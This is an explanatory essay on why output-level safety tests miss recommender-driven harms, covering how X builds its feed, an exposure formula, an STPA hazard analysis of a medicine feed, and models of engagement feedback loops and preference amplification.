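# Evaluating AI harms at the level of the system rather than the output: the case of recommender amplification

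## Background: single outputs, feeds and information environments

AI companies mostly test their models for safety one output at a time, and social media platforms mostly moderate one post at a time. A reviewer or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) decides whether a single text, image or video is false, abusive or illegal. Suppose a woman posts a photograph of an empty bread shelf in her supermarket with the caption "No bread left at my local shop". The picture is real and the caption is true and polite, so the post passes every check. If ten people see it, they are probably her neighbours, and a few of them try another shop. But if it reaches ten million people, many may buy bread they hadn't planned to buy, and shops that had plenty may run out the next day.

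A recommender system, the software that selects and orders content for each user, largely determines which of these happens. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), so they help shape the information environment, which is all the content, sources and signals from which a population learns about the world.

Output-level evaluation tests or labels single items that a model or a user produces, apart from how they spread. System-level evaluation measures what models, recommender systems and users cause together, such as who sees what and how it affects them. The two differ in what they measure rather than in how strict they are, so even a stricter output-level evaluation would find no fault in the bread post.

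The same point holds for posts that really are harmful. Two hypothetical platforms each have 1,000 harmful posts. The first platform's filter catches 990 of them, but its recommender system shows each of the remaining ten to a million people. The second platform's filter catches only 900, and each of the remaining 100 reaches a thousand people. Exposure is the number of times a platform shows content to users, counted in impressions (one impression is one user seeing one item once). Harmful posts get ten million impressions on the first platform and a hundred thousand on the second, so the platform with the stricter filter has a hundred times the exposure.

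The two kinds of evaluation also depend on each other. Total exposure to harmful items is the sum, over all items *i*, of *h*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ, where *h*ᵢ is 1 if item *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *n*ᵢ is its number of impressions. The first factor is an output-level label. The second comes from the platform's impression records and can't be inferred from the item.

### How a platform builds a feed

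X is the platform outsiders can examine most closely, because it has published large parts of its code, first in 2023 and several times since. Most of the detail below comes from those releases, but outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs, as Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. The general design is common to the industry. Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a non-technical account by a computer scientist, judges that the similarities between the major platforms' algorithms outweigh the differences.

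A recommender starts with a pool of posts it could show a given user. On YouTube, the pool includes nearly any video. On Facebook, it was for a long time mostly updates from friends and from pages the user had chosen. The follow network, which records which accounts follow which others, divides the pool into posts from accounts the user follows and posts from everyone else. Platforms have been drawing more and more on the second group. On TikTok's main feed, following someone matters relatively little.

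Scoring every post for every user would take far too much computation, so a step that needs less computation, called candidate generation, first narrows the pool. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), Twitter's 2023 system gathered roughly 1,500 candidates for each request, about half of them from accounts the user followed. X (2026) describes two routes in the current system. One fetches recent posts from followed accounts. The other turns the user's history into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and retrieves the posts whose own embeddings match it most closely. The bread photograph might reach a stranger this way because the stranger has liked other pictures of shops. A post that neither route retrieves will not appear among the ranked posts, even if it would have scored well.

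The ranking model then predicts what the user would do with each candidate. X's current model estimates fifteen probabilities, including the chances that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, block its author or report it. Most of these actions are forms of engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Platforms have wider aims, such as earning revenue and having users come back next month, but as Narayanan explains, nobody has a good way to tie those aims to the choice of one post for one person at one moment. Platforms can measure clicks and likes immediately for every post.

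A weighted sum turns the predictions into a single score:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, and each *w* is the weight the company gives that action. Blocks and reports have negative weights. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Li and Gao note that the reply weight had fallen to 5.0 in the weights X published in August 2026.

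An example with invented probabilities shows what such a change can do. Suppose the model gives the bread photograph a 20% chance of a like, 5% of a repost and 1% of a reply, and gives a complaint about parking 4%, 1% and 2%. With the 2023 weights, the photograph scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.285 and the complaint scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.30, so the complaint ranks first. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 and the other two stay the same, the photograph ranks first, by 0.20 to 0.13, even though neither post has changed. Platforms often adjust these weights. Twitter's published file had already changed once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a commentary on the 2023 release.

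Moderation also shapes the feed. Other models score each item for spam, violence or abuse, and the platform can use a score to delete the post, send it to a human reviewer or quietly show it to fewer people, which users call shadowbanning. In X's 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found a layer in which Grok, the company's own large language model, attaches thirteen annotations to each post when X switches the layer on. Four filters can then remove posts that Grok has marked as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Grok also labels posts with terms such as "slop" and "low quality", which the released code does not define. Output-level judgements are therefore already part of the recommender system, and an error in one changes who sees what. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that in August 2026 X gave users a way to check their content for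 restrictions.

People also write some rules by hand for business or practical reasons. The 2025 code drops every candidate older than 48 hours before it reaches the ranking model. It multiplies the score of a reply by 0.75, and the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow by another 0.75, so a reply from an unfollowed account keeps 0.5625 of its original score. These are the defaults in the code, which X can override on the live service. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone could buy with a subscription, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. The 2025 release no longer applies those boosts, although the checkmark remains an input to the ranking model. X now states that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". There are fewer hand-written rules than before,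 but the same document still lists a step that lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, an adjustment for posts from outside the follow network and a dozen filters.

Finally, the software mixes the chosen posts with advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow, and the user scrolls. Position matters a great deal because people rarely reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, when the ranking mostly reordered posts from accounts they followed. The platform logs what the user does with each item. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. The platform uses these records to train the next version of the models, and any new follows change the next pool of candidates. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations change behaviour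 and the changed behaviour alters later recommendations.

People usually use "the algorithm" to mean a platform's ranking model. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, concludes that "the algorithm" is the entire system, including the search engine and the model that suggests accounts to follow. The essay's reason is that every component affects whom users follow, and the follow network affects the ranking. If the suggestion model favours the woman with the bread photograph, for example, more people follow her, and her next post enters more feeds as a post from a followed account. She gains even if the ranking model treats her exactly like everyone else.

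Narayanan argues that patterns such as negativity on Twitter come from design and user behaviour acting on each other, and objects to the habit of choosing between "people on Twitter are too negative" and "the Twitter algorithm rewards negativity". A platform can therefore test each component separately and still miss an effect that appears only when the components run together with real users.

### Where generative AI comes in

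Generative AI now has three roles in this process. The most familiar is author. A language model can write the caption about the bread, and an image model can produce the picture of the shelf. Output-level tests suit this role well because there is a text or a picture to examine.

A model in a recommender system often produces nothing that a reader would recognize as content. Grok's annotations are labels. X's current ranking model reuses the design of an early version of Grok but does a different job from the chatbot. It takes in what a user has liked, replied to and shared, and outputs probabilities. TikTok uses a generative model in candidate generation for one category of its videos. Its *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026, unrelated to X) describes how the model generates points in embedding space and the system then looks up the existing videos nearest to them. Meta may go further. Its chief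 executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Probabilities and coordinates like these help determine whether ten people or ten million see a post, but a toxicity test can't be applied to them.

In the third role, a model acts as an assistant that helps a user decide what to look at. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) presents a prototype in which a language model analyses the user's interests and offers three or four options, and the recommender system takes the conversation as input. Each of the assistant's replies may be harmless and accurate while the conversation steers the feed towards content the user would not otherwise have seen. The conversation could equally give users more say over their feeds. In *Meet the algorithm you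 can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) introduce MySky, a tool for that purpose that is not a chatbot, which lets users of the social network Bluesky look inside their own feed and change it.

### Three kinds of harm

Debates about recommender systems often conflate harms that need different evidence. The simplest is exposure to harmful items, such as extremist recruitment, dangerous medical advice or a fabricated video of a candidate. The item itself is harmful, and the system determines how many people see it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay observes that any amplification of overtly harmful content is unwanted. Amplification here means the exposure that content gets under one ranking relative to a stated baseline. To measure this harm, an evaluator needs little more than reliable labels and impression counts.

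A feed can give a distorted overall picture even when every item in it is acceptable. If 2% of a country's supermarkets have run out of bread but 60% of the posts about bread in people's feeds show empty shelves, a person who relies on the feed will badly misjudge the bread supply, even if every photograph is genuine. Removing false posts would not help in that case. To measure the distortion, an evaluator has to choose a reference for comparison and defend it. This is difficult because nobody expects a feed to be a random sample of the world, and newspapers have always favoured unusual events. When the question is whose opinions get attention, people disagree about the standard itself. Some think a skewed distribution is fine if it matches what users want, and others would like platforms to promote voices that have had little attention in the past.

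The information environment can also change. If pictures of empty shelves do well, some users will look for empty shelves to photograph, and a local page that used to summarize council meetings may start posting such pictures instead or shut down. Narayanan warns that a ranking change that devalues one type of content could wipe out a creator at any time. This harm concerns what people post, which sources survive and whom users follow, and it can reach people who never open the app. It can also outlast the ranking that caused it. If the platform went back to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, users would still be following the accounts that the old ranking had helped them find, and any local page that had shut down would still be closed.

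## What tests of single outputs measure, and what they leave out

An output-level test of a language model starts with a set of prompts. To find out how often a model gives false medical advice, a developer might write 2,000 health questions and sample five answers to each. Doctors, a classifier or another language model then mark each answer as acceptable or false. If 10 of the 10,000 answers are false, the failure rate is 0.1%, which the developer compares with a limit or the previous version's rate. Many published measures have this form. The HONEST score, for example, is the proportion of a model's completions that contain offensive content. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) lists it among 791 measures of AI ethics collected from 257 papers.

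These tests cost little to run once the prompts exist and software does the marking. Anyone with access to the model can repeat them with the same prompts and compare the results. All the answers come from one model, so its developer is responsible for the failures and can retrain the model to reduce them, even before release. For some dangers, the content of a single answer is most of what matters. Working instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are dangerous even if only one person reads them.

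A failure rate is useful only if the prompts and the marking are sound. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for harmful stereotypes that counted associations between pairs of words, including harmless ones such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". In addition, only 26.9% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so a developer may learn that a score has risen without learning whether the model is now unacceptable.

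Better prompts and clearer limits would fix those faults, but the test would still score one response at a time. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), reviews of the field have found that most safety evaluations score individual responses to prompts that researchers chose. Evaluations that involve people or longer conversations tend to assume a malicious user.

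### From failure rate to exposure

Suppose that a share *p* of the items in a pool is harmful, and that the ranking gives each harmful item *r* times as many impressions, on average, as each other item. A pool of *N* items then has *pN* harmful items and (1 − *p*)*N* others. If each of the others gets *m* impressions, the harmful items get *pN* × *rm* impressions in total and the others get (1 − *p*)*N* × *m*. *N* and *m* cancel out, which leaves the harmful items' share of all impressions:

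harmful exposure = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose two models write posts. Model A produces a harmful post 0.1% of the time, and the ranking shows those posts 20 times as often as the rest, so its harmful exposure is 0.02 / 1.019, or about 2%. Model B produces harmful posts twice as often, at 0.2%, but the ranking shows them no more often than any others, so its harmful exposure is 0.2%. In every million impressions of each model's posts, users see about 19,600 harmful posts from Model A and 2,000 from Model B, so the model that is safer per output causes about ten times the harmful exposure.

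The two models could even be on the same platform. Model A's rare failures might be vivid fabrications that people rush to answer, while Model B's are dull mistakes about dates. So *r* depends partly on the kind of failure a model produces, and a failure rate that counts every failure equally doesn't measure that.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an impression is harmful are *r* times the odds that an item in the pool is harmful. If a developer halves a small failure rate and *r* doubles, harmful exposure stays about the same. Model A loses its advantage over Model B once *r* is just above 2. A platform can push *r* below 1 by showing harmful posts to fewer people, and if *p* is zero, no ranking can create harmful exposure. Unlike amplification, which compares the exposure of the same content under two rankings, *r* compares harmful items with other items under a single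 ranking.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides a small dataset for trying the formula. In the study, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) built a news recommender, which was tested on 90 articles, half of them misinformation. A ranking by views would put 36 misinformation articles and 14 others in the top 50. Since the pool has 45 of each, a misinformation article is about 2.6 times as likely to get a place. With *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 36/14, the formula gives 72%, which is the actual share of misinformation in the top 50. Here *r* is based on places in a list instead of impressions. The dataset's engagement counts are synthetic, so the result illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence about real readers.

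Even an accurate figure for harmful exposure doesn't show which users see the harmful posts. An average of 2% could mean that every user sees two harmful posts in a hundred, or that one user in fifty sees only harmful posts while the rest see none. These are very different problems, and a platform can tell them apart only by counting impressions for each user.

### When every post is true

The formula also works when no single post is at fault, as with the bread photographs. Suppose 1,000 people start taking a new blood-pressure tablet. It suits 900 of them, and 100 get headaches. Each person writes one honest post, perhaps with a chatbot's help. Worried readers reply to the headache posts, and the ranking starts showing each of those 20 times as often as each of the others. With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 20, headache posts get 2 / 2.9 of the impressions, or 69%. Someone who reads ten posts about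 the tablet will see about seven complaints, and may well conclude that most people who take it get headaches. Some readers who need the tablet may stop taking it.

An output-level test for false statements would correctly report a failure rate of zero here, because none of the headache posts contains a false statement. A reviewer who read all 1,000 posts would get an accurate picture of the tablet. This differs from attaching a false claim to a genuine photograph, which Weidinger and colleagues describe as a common form of audiovisual misinformation, because a careful reviewer can catch a false caption in the post itself.

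Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that when a platform marks some content as fake, people find the unmarked content more believable. Users could therefore end up trusting false posts that nobody had checked, even if every label were correct. To detect this effect, an evaluator would have to show people a mix of marked and unmarked posts.

### What researchers have counted so far

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating generative AI at three layers. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters, so output-level tests belong there. The human interaction layer covers what happens to the people who use the system. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

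Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as a case study. At the capability layer, an evaluator can check how often a model's statements are false and how realistic its invented images look. These checks do not show whether anyone is misled. A video of a cat scuba diving is false, for example, but fools hardly anybody. At the human interaction layer, experiments can test whether people believe the outputs are genuine and whether their opinions change. At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the media or estimate how much of what a population reads and watches is false or synthetic. As a template for such an estimate, Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2020 study that measured the prevalence of fake news in nationally representative samples of Americans' phone, computer and television use.

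They also collected all the evaluations of social and ethical risks from generative AI that they knew of up to October 10, 2023, and counted them by layer. Most were at the capability layer, and evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were "rare". Three quarters tested text, only four tested audio, and none tested video. The count is now three years old and was made less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

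The review by Rismani and colleagues, whose search for papers ended in February 2024, covers AI systems of all kinds and supports the same conclusion. Of its 791 measures, 57.3% concern the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between users and outputs (a measure can count more than once). Few measures cover a whole system, and most of those deal with energy use or emissions. Rismani and colleagues linked 205 measures to societal harms, but none of these concerned cultural, socio-economic or civic harm. They also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. The HONEST score, for instance, shows that a model produces offensive text, but not who read the text or how it affected them.

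A more recent review, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. It checked them for seven kinds of information, including bias, sensitive content, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

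Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, from their review because those depend on how others deploy a model. The review therefore can't show how many system-level evaluations exist, but it does show that developers report little even about properties they can measure themselves before release.

### Testing interactions and groups

Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, proposes testing for harm during a user's conversation with a chatbot. Cha objects that most audits use a model with no memory of the user, check it once, and assume that the same things harm everyone in a demographic group. A chatbot that adapts to each user has no single behaviour to audit. What a user finds harmful can also change. Cha imagines a user who at first likes getting suggestions for food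 from their own culture but later finds them reductive. Under Cha's proposal, users could flag a harmful response, and the flag would influence what the chatbot does next. They could also adopt or reject descriptions of harm written by other users.

This is a position paper, and Cha has not tested such a tool. Cha acknowledges that people may not trust a large company with these reports and that some may misuse them. The proposal also covers only harms that users can recognize and report. A patient who sees seven headache posts in ten cannot tell from the feed alone that the selection is skewed.

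Recent experiments with groups of AI agents show how little separate responses can reveal about their joint result. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested 24 groups of nine agents. Each agent could send a request to A, send one to B, or wait. To finish all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to A and at least two to B. In one condition, all nine members of a group saw the same number in their prompts. In the other, each member saw a different number. Overall, the two conditions used exactly the same set of prompts.

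An evaluator who pooled the agents' responses and counted the choices of A would also have seen practically no difference. With the model Sol, 160 of the 216 agents chose A when their group shared a number, and 158 did when the numbers were mixed. But agents that saw the same number tended to choose alike, so no group with a shared number finished all eight jobs, while nine of the mixed groups did. This result comes from one set of 24 numbers, and other sets might give a larger or smaller gap.

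Bad timing can also lead to a bad result even when each agent behaves well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. It used 77 scenarios in four settings, with tasks that current models can do, so that any difference would come from coordination. In one setting, agents arranged shared meals and trips, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent fulfilled the request about twice as often as the teams. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request. But the request had entered the text that the agent was working from before it committed in only 47% to 67% of those runs. A reviewer could have approved every message and still missed that the order went through too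 early.

The remedy was therefore to change the platform. The researchers reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout while the agent had unread messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of these reruns kept the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. Teams also don't always do worse than a single agent. In another setting, a clinic with a full calendar, clearer booking instructions raised the Claude Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent, without those instructions, succeeded 84.3% of the time.

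In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues asked either one agent or a team to build a news recommender. Each team had a manager and eight coders, each responsible for one module. The recommender was supposed to keep misinformation to at most 5% of the top 50 articles and get at least five million views, but no ranking of the available articles could meet both goals. With four of the five models tested, the teams' recommenders scored 12 to 17 percentage points worse on misinformation than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the gap was only 3 points. Yet Mythos Preview had the largest gap on a second task, which was to build software that identifies hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with the teams' software than with the single agent's. A developer who had tested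 only single agents could not have predicted either gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder on a team looked after one module, and teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished software on real data or fix the harm they found. On average across the models, the single agent scored 24 points better than the team, but only 4 points better once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. For the recommender, this explanation held consistently for only one model, Claude Opus 4.7. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

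### A hazard analysis of a feed

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. They used to assess safety by asking how each part of a machine could fail. An alternative, system safety, looks at the whole system, including the people and organizations that run it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built on that tradition with STAMP, her model of how accidents happen, set out in *Engineering a Safer World*. Parts can cause an accident together even when each works as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer wrongly registers a landing and disables the thrusters in mid-air, a command that would have been correct on the ground.

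System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a way to look for such accidents before they happen. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarizes the method's four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to them. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard in a particular context. Finally, they work out what could cause those actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains that analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy.

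A short analysis can use the blood-pressure tablet as its example. The figures in the constraint are invented, and the last row adds a measure for checking whether the feed satisfies the constraint.

| Element | Entry for the feed |
|---|---|
| Loss | Patients have strokes after giving up a tablet that they need. |
| Hazard | A user's feed greatly overstates how often the tablet causes headaches. |
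| Unsafe control action | The ranking software adds another headache post to a feed in which headache posts already dominate what the user has seen about the tablet. |
| Constraint | For users who see at least 100 posts about the tablet in a month, headache posts make up no more than 20% of them. |
| Measure | The headache posts' share of each such user's monthly impressions of posts about the tablet. |

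The control structure explains why the platform might not notice the hazard. The ranking software controls the feed, and the company's staff control the software by setting its weights. The software receives data on clicks, replies and watch time, and the staff see totals of these. Nobody receives information about what users now believe or whether they still take their tablets. Like the computer on the spacecraft, the software can do what its designers intended with the information it has. If frightened readers reply a lot, the feed will even appear to be doing well in the records.

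Unsafe control actions don't always involve showing something. Thomas's earlier slides, *STPA Introduction* (2020), list four possibilities: a controller can act when it shouldn't, fail to act when it should, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue an action for too long or stop it too soon. A feed can fail in each of these ways. It might add one headache post too many, never show a pharmacist's explanation to a patient who has read dozens of complaints, or show the explanation a week after the patient has stopped taking the tablet. The company might also limit headache posts during a scare and lift the limit too soon. A test of single posts would find none of these failures, two of which involve a missing or late post.

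In the example, the tablet causes headaches in 10% of patients, so the constraint allows a feed to show up to twice the true rate. To keep the average at or below 20%, the platform must keep *r* at or below 2.25. With *r* at 20, the share is 69%, and the feed fails. The staff could lower the weight on replies for posts about medicines and then repeat the analysis, since the new rule might create other hazards, such as burying an early warning about a dangerous side effect.

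The measure in the table detects a hazard, which has not necessarily caused harm. Researchers would need a survey or prescription records to find out whether patients had stopped taking the tablet. STPA also gives no probabilities, and its results depend on which losses the analysts choose to consider. The method takes a lot of expert labour. Engineers have mainly used it for systems such as aircraft, although *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* applies it to software with machine learning. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) extends it to public registers of algorithms, with help from people outside the engineering team.

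### Can a developer test a system it doesn't control?

Companies that train language models can object that they usually don't run the platforms where the posts appear. They can't see the impressions or choose the ranking, and they can't separate their own effect on public opinion from the effects of newspapers, politicians and other models. Reuel and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that developers of general-purpose models often don't know how others will use them. If nobody can assign an effect to one company, it seems unfair to expect that company to test for it.

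But no single company has to do the whole test. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, divide the work between providers, who make a model available, and deployers, who build it into a product. Providers would disclose whom they supply and study how their development choices affect later results. Deployers are closer to users, so they would evaluate the product in use and disclose how they personalize it. The paper is about fairness, but the same division suits the exposure formula. The model's developer can measure *p* for each kind of failure, and the platform can calculate *r* from its impression records. Neither has to explain a whole country's opinions. A company that supplies both the model and the feed, as X does with Grok, can measure both.

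Developers can also test some system effects before release. The experiments with teams of agents tested such effects without any public deployment, and Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. These tests cost far more to run than a set of prompts. Paliskara and colleagues report that one pass through 74 of their scenarios with teams of Claude Opus 5 agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Developers' priorities, as well as the cost, help explain why they don't report such effects. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, developers said they gave reporting on social impacts low priority unless it helped customers adopt the product or a rule required it.

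The objection is much stronger for slow changes such as a general loss of trust in the news. Weidinger and colleagues note that researchers can measure such changes only after deployment, when the evidence may come too late to prevent harm, and that small trials can mislead because effects may disappear once everyone uses a system. No developer can answer those questions alone, which is one argument for legally requiring large platforms to assess risks and give researchers data. Even *r*, which a platform can calculate today, may be different next month because it depends on which posts people answer and what creators learn to write, and both can change in response to the ranking.

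## How engagement ranking and user behaviour reinforce each other

The ratio *r* can rise while the posts stay the same, because a ranking model learns from how people responded to posts that earlier rankings showed them. The process starts with the score the platform gives a post for a particular user.

### What the weights do

For a user *u* and a post *i*, the usual scoring rule multiplies the predicted probability *P* of each action *a* by its weight *w* and adds up the results:

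score(*u*, *i*) = Σₐ *w*(*a*) × *P*(*a* | *u*, *i*)

The rule multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a user will take that action, so a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score much. In the code that X published in August 2026, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance that a user will report a post, the score falls by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like would add. Copying a post's link, another rare action, had a weight of 20, according to *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). People often assume that the weights apply to the likes and reports a post already has, which led to the claim that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code, explains this mistake.

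In the earlier example, the bread photograph has a predicted 20% chance of a like, 5% of a repost and 1% of a reply, while the parking complaint has 4%, 1% and 2%. If a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply *w*, the photograph scores 0.15 + 0.01*w* and the complaint 0.03 + 0.02*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 12. In the August code, *w* is normally 5, which puts the photograph first, but it rises to 20 for an original post whose author and viewer follow each other. If the viewer has a mutual follow with the complaint's author but not with the photographer, the complaint ranks first, by 0.43 to 0.20, even though the predicted probabilities have not changed.

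### Once round the loop

The platform trains its next model on users' logged reactions to posts that the previous model chose. The log contains no reactions to posts that the platform never showed, and it records that a user replied but not whether the user was grateful or furious.

A user's feed can become much narrower even if their tastes never change. Suppose someone clicks on 30% of the football posts they see and 20% of the gardening posts. A crude recommender starts with 50 posts of each and gets 15 clicks on football and 10 on gardening. Football has 60% of the clicks, so the recommender gives it 60% of the next hundred posts. The ratio of football to gardening posts grows by half each round. Football takes up 88% of the feed after five rounds and 98% after ten.

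The recommender errs by counting clicks without allowing for how often it showed each topic. If it compared click rates instead, it would get 30% for football and 20% for gardening every time. But if it then sorted strictly by those rates, it would put all the football items first, and the user might never scroll far enough to reach the gardening items.

In this example, only the user's own clicks affect the feed, but real platforms also use other people's behaviour. If thousands of strangers share a transfer rumour, a ranking based on popularity moves it up for everyone, including someone who opened an account this morning. The loop through a user's own tastes and the loop through popularity call for different remedies. A button that clears a user's history would interrupt the first but not the second.

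### A model of drifting tastes

Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Meta studied what happens if recommendations also change what a user likes. Their 2021 paper, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, describes a model based on matrix factorization, a standard method of predicting tastes. The method starts from a table of reactions, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most of the table is empty because each user has seen only a small share of the items. The method finds a short list of numbers for each user and each item, so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products comes close to the known reactions. The same calculation scores items the user hasn't seen. If a user's numbers are (2, −1) and a video's are (1, 0.5), the score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5.

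The model's main assumption is that users' tastes drift. After seeing an item that suits them, users come to like that kind of item slightly more, and after seeing one that doesn't, slightly less. The size of the drift depends on the item's score. Bhagat and colleagues proved that without outside intervention, even mild drift never settles at a fixed point where further recommendations no longer change users' tastes. In their simulations, the probability of liking an item climbed towards 1 if it started above one half and fell towards 0 if it started below. They call this preference amplification.

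A simplified model with invented numbers shows how a slight preference grows. Suppose a user with score *s* has a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) of liking a topic, and each round of recommendations multiplies the score by 1.1. A user who starts with a score of 0.2 has a 55% chance of liking the topic. This rises to 63% after ten rounds, 79% after twenty and 97% after thirty. A user who starts out almost the same, with a score of −0.2 and a 45% chance, falls to 3% after thirty rounds.

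Randomness in the ranking weakens the effect. Bhagat and colleagues' recommender picks items at random but favours those with higher scores, and a parameter β sets how strongly it favours them. In a common rule of this kind, an item's chance of being picked is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its score. If two items score 0.6 and 0.4, the recommender picks the first 55% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 20. At high values of β it almost always shows the top-scoring items, and amplification in the simulations was strongest at these values. A platform can therefore slow the loop by showing some posts that its model ranks lower, though users may then see more posts they don't like today.

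Bhagat and colleagues also varied the share of problematic items in the model's pool, which corresponds to *p* in the exposure formula. Even when the share was low, a user with some initial liking for such items was more and more likely to get them. A moderation filter that removes most harmful posts lowers *p* for everybody, but the ranking keeps raising *r* for a user like this.

Bhagat and colleagues then ran an experiment on a large video recommender. They lowered the rank of videos with borderline nudity, which the platform allowed, for users who had consistently seen many of them. Exposure fell, and overall engagement rose by 2%, so the old ranking had been showing these users too many such videos even if engagement was the only goal. The summary reports no measurement of the users' tastes, so the experiment doesn't show that they had drifted. Tastes could also drift away from a topic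 if users get bored after fifty videos on it.

### A model of popularity

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026), published in the *Journal of Public Economics*, models a feedback loop that works through the popularity of items while users' tastes stay fixed. People want to know some quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person and each news item has an estimate of it, and these estimates follow bell curves centred on the truth. Before clicking, a person can tell only whether an item leans their way. Most people prefer items that do, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top of the list.

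After clicking on an item, a person sees its exact position and may "highlight" it, for example by liking or sharing it. People highlight only items within half a standard deviation of their own estimate, and those with extreme estimates are more likely to highlight anything. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability that someone is the kind of person who highlights is 1 − e^(−*z*²/2), where *z* is the distance between their estimate and the centre in standard deviations. This probability is zero at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

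A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click with a highlight adds 1 + η, where η is the extra weight the platform gives to highlights. Suppose a moderate article has 100 clicks and 2 highlights, while an extreme one has 60 clicks and 20 highlights. Their popularity is 100 + 2η and 60 + 20η, so the extreme article ranks higher once η is above about 2.2. It then gets more clicks because of its higher position, and some of the people who click also highlight it, which raises its popularity further.

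Germano and colleagues found that the clicks on items at position *y* are roughly in proportion to

(1 + η*μ*(*y*)) × *f*(*y*)

where *f*(*y*) is how common such items are and *μ*(*y*) is how readily people highlight them. When η is zero, clicks follow the supply of items, which is densest near the truth. As η grows, clicks increasingly follow the highlighting, which has a peak on either side of the truth. Engagement rises, which gives the platform a reason to choose a high η. Misinformation, which here means the average distance between the truth and the items people click on, rises as well. So does polarization, the distance between what the two sides click on. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarization from 1.8 to 2.8. Germano and colleagues call this "crowding out the truth". The pool contains the same kinds of items at either setting,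 so an output-level test of the pool couldn't detect the change.

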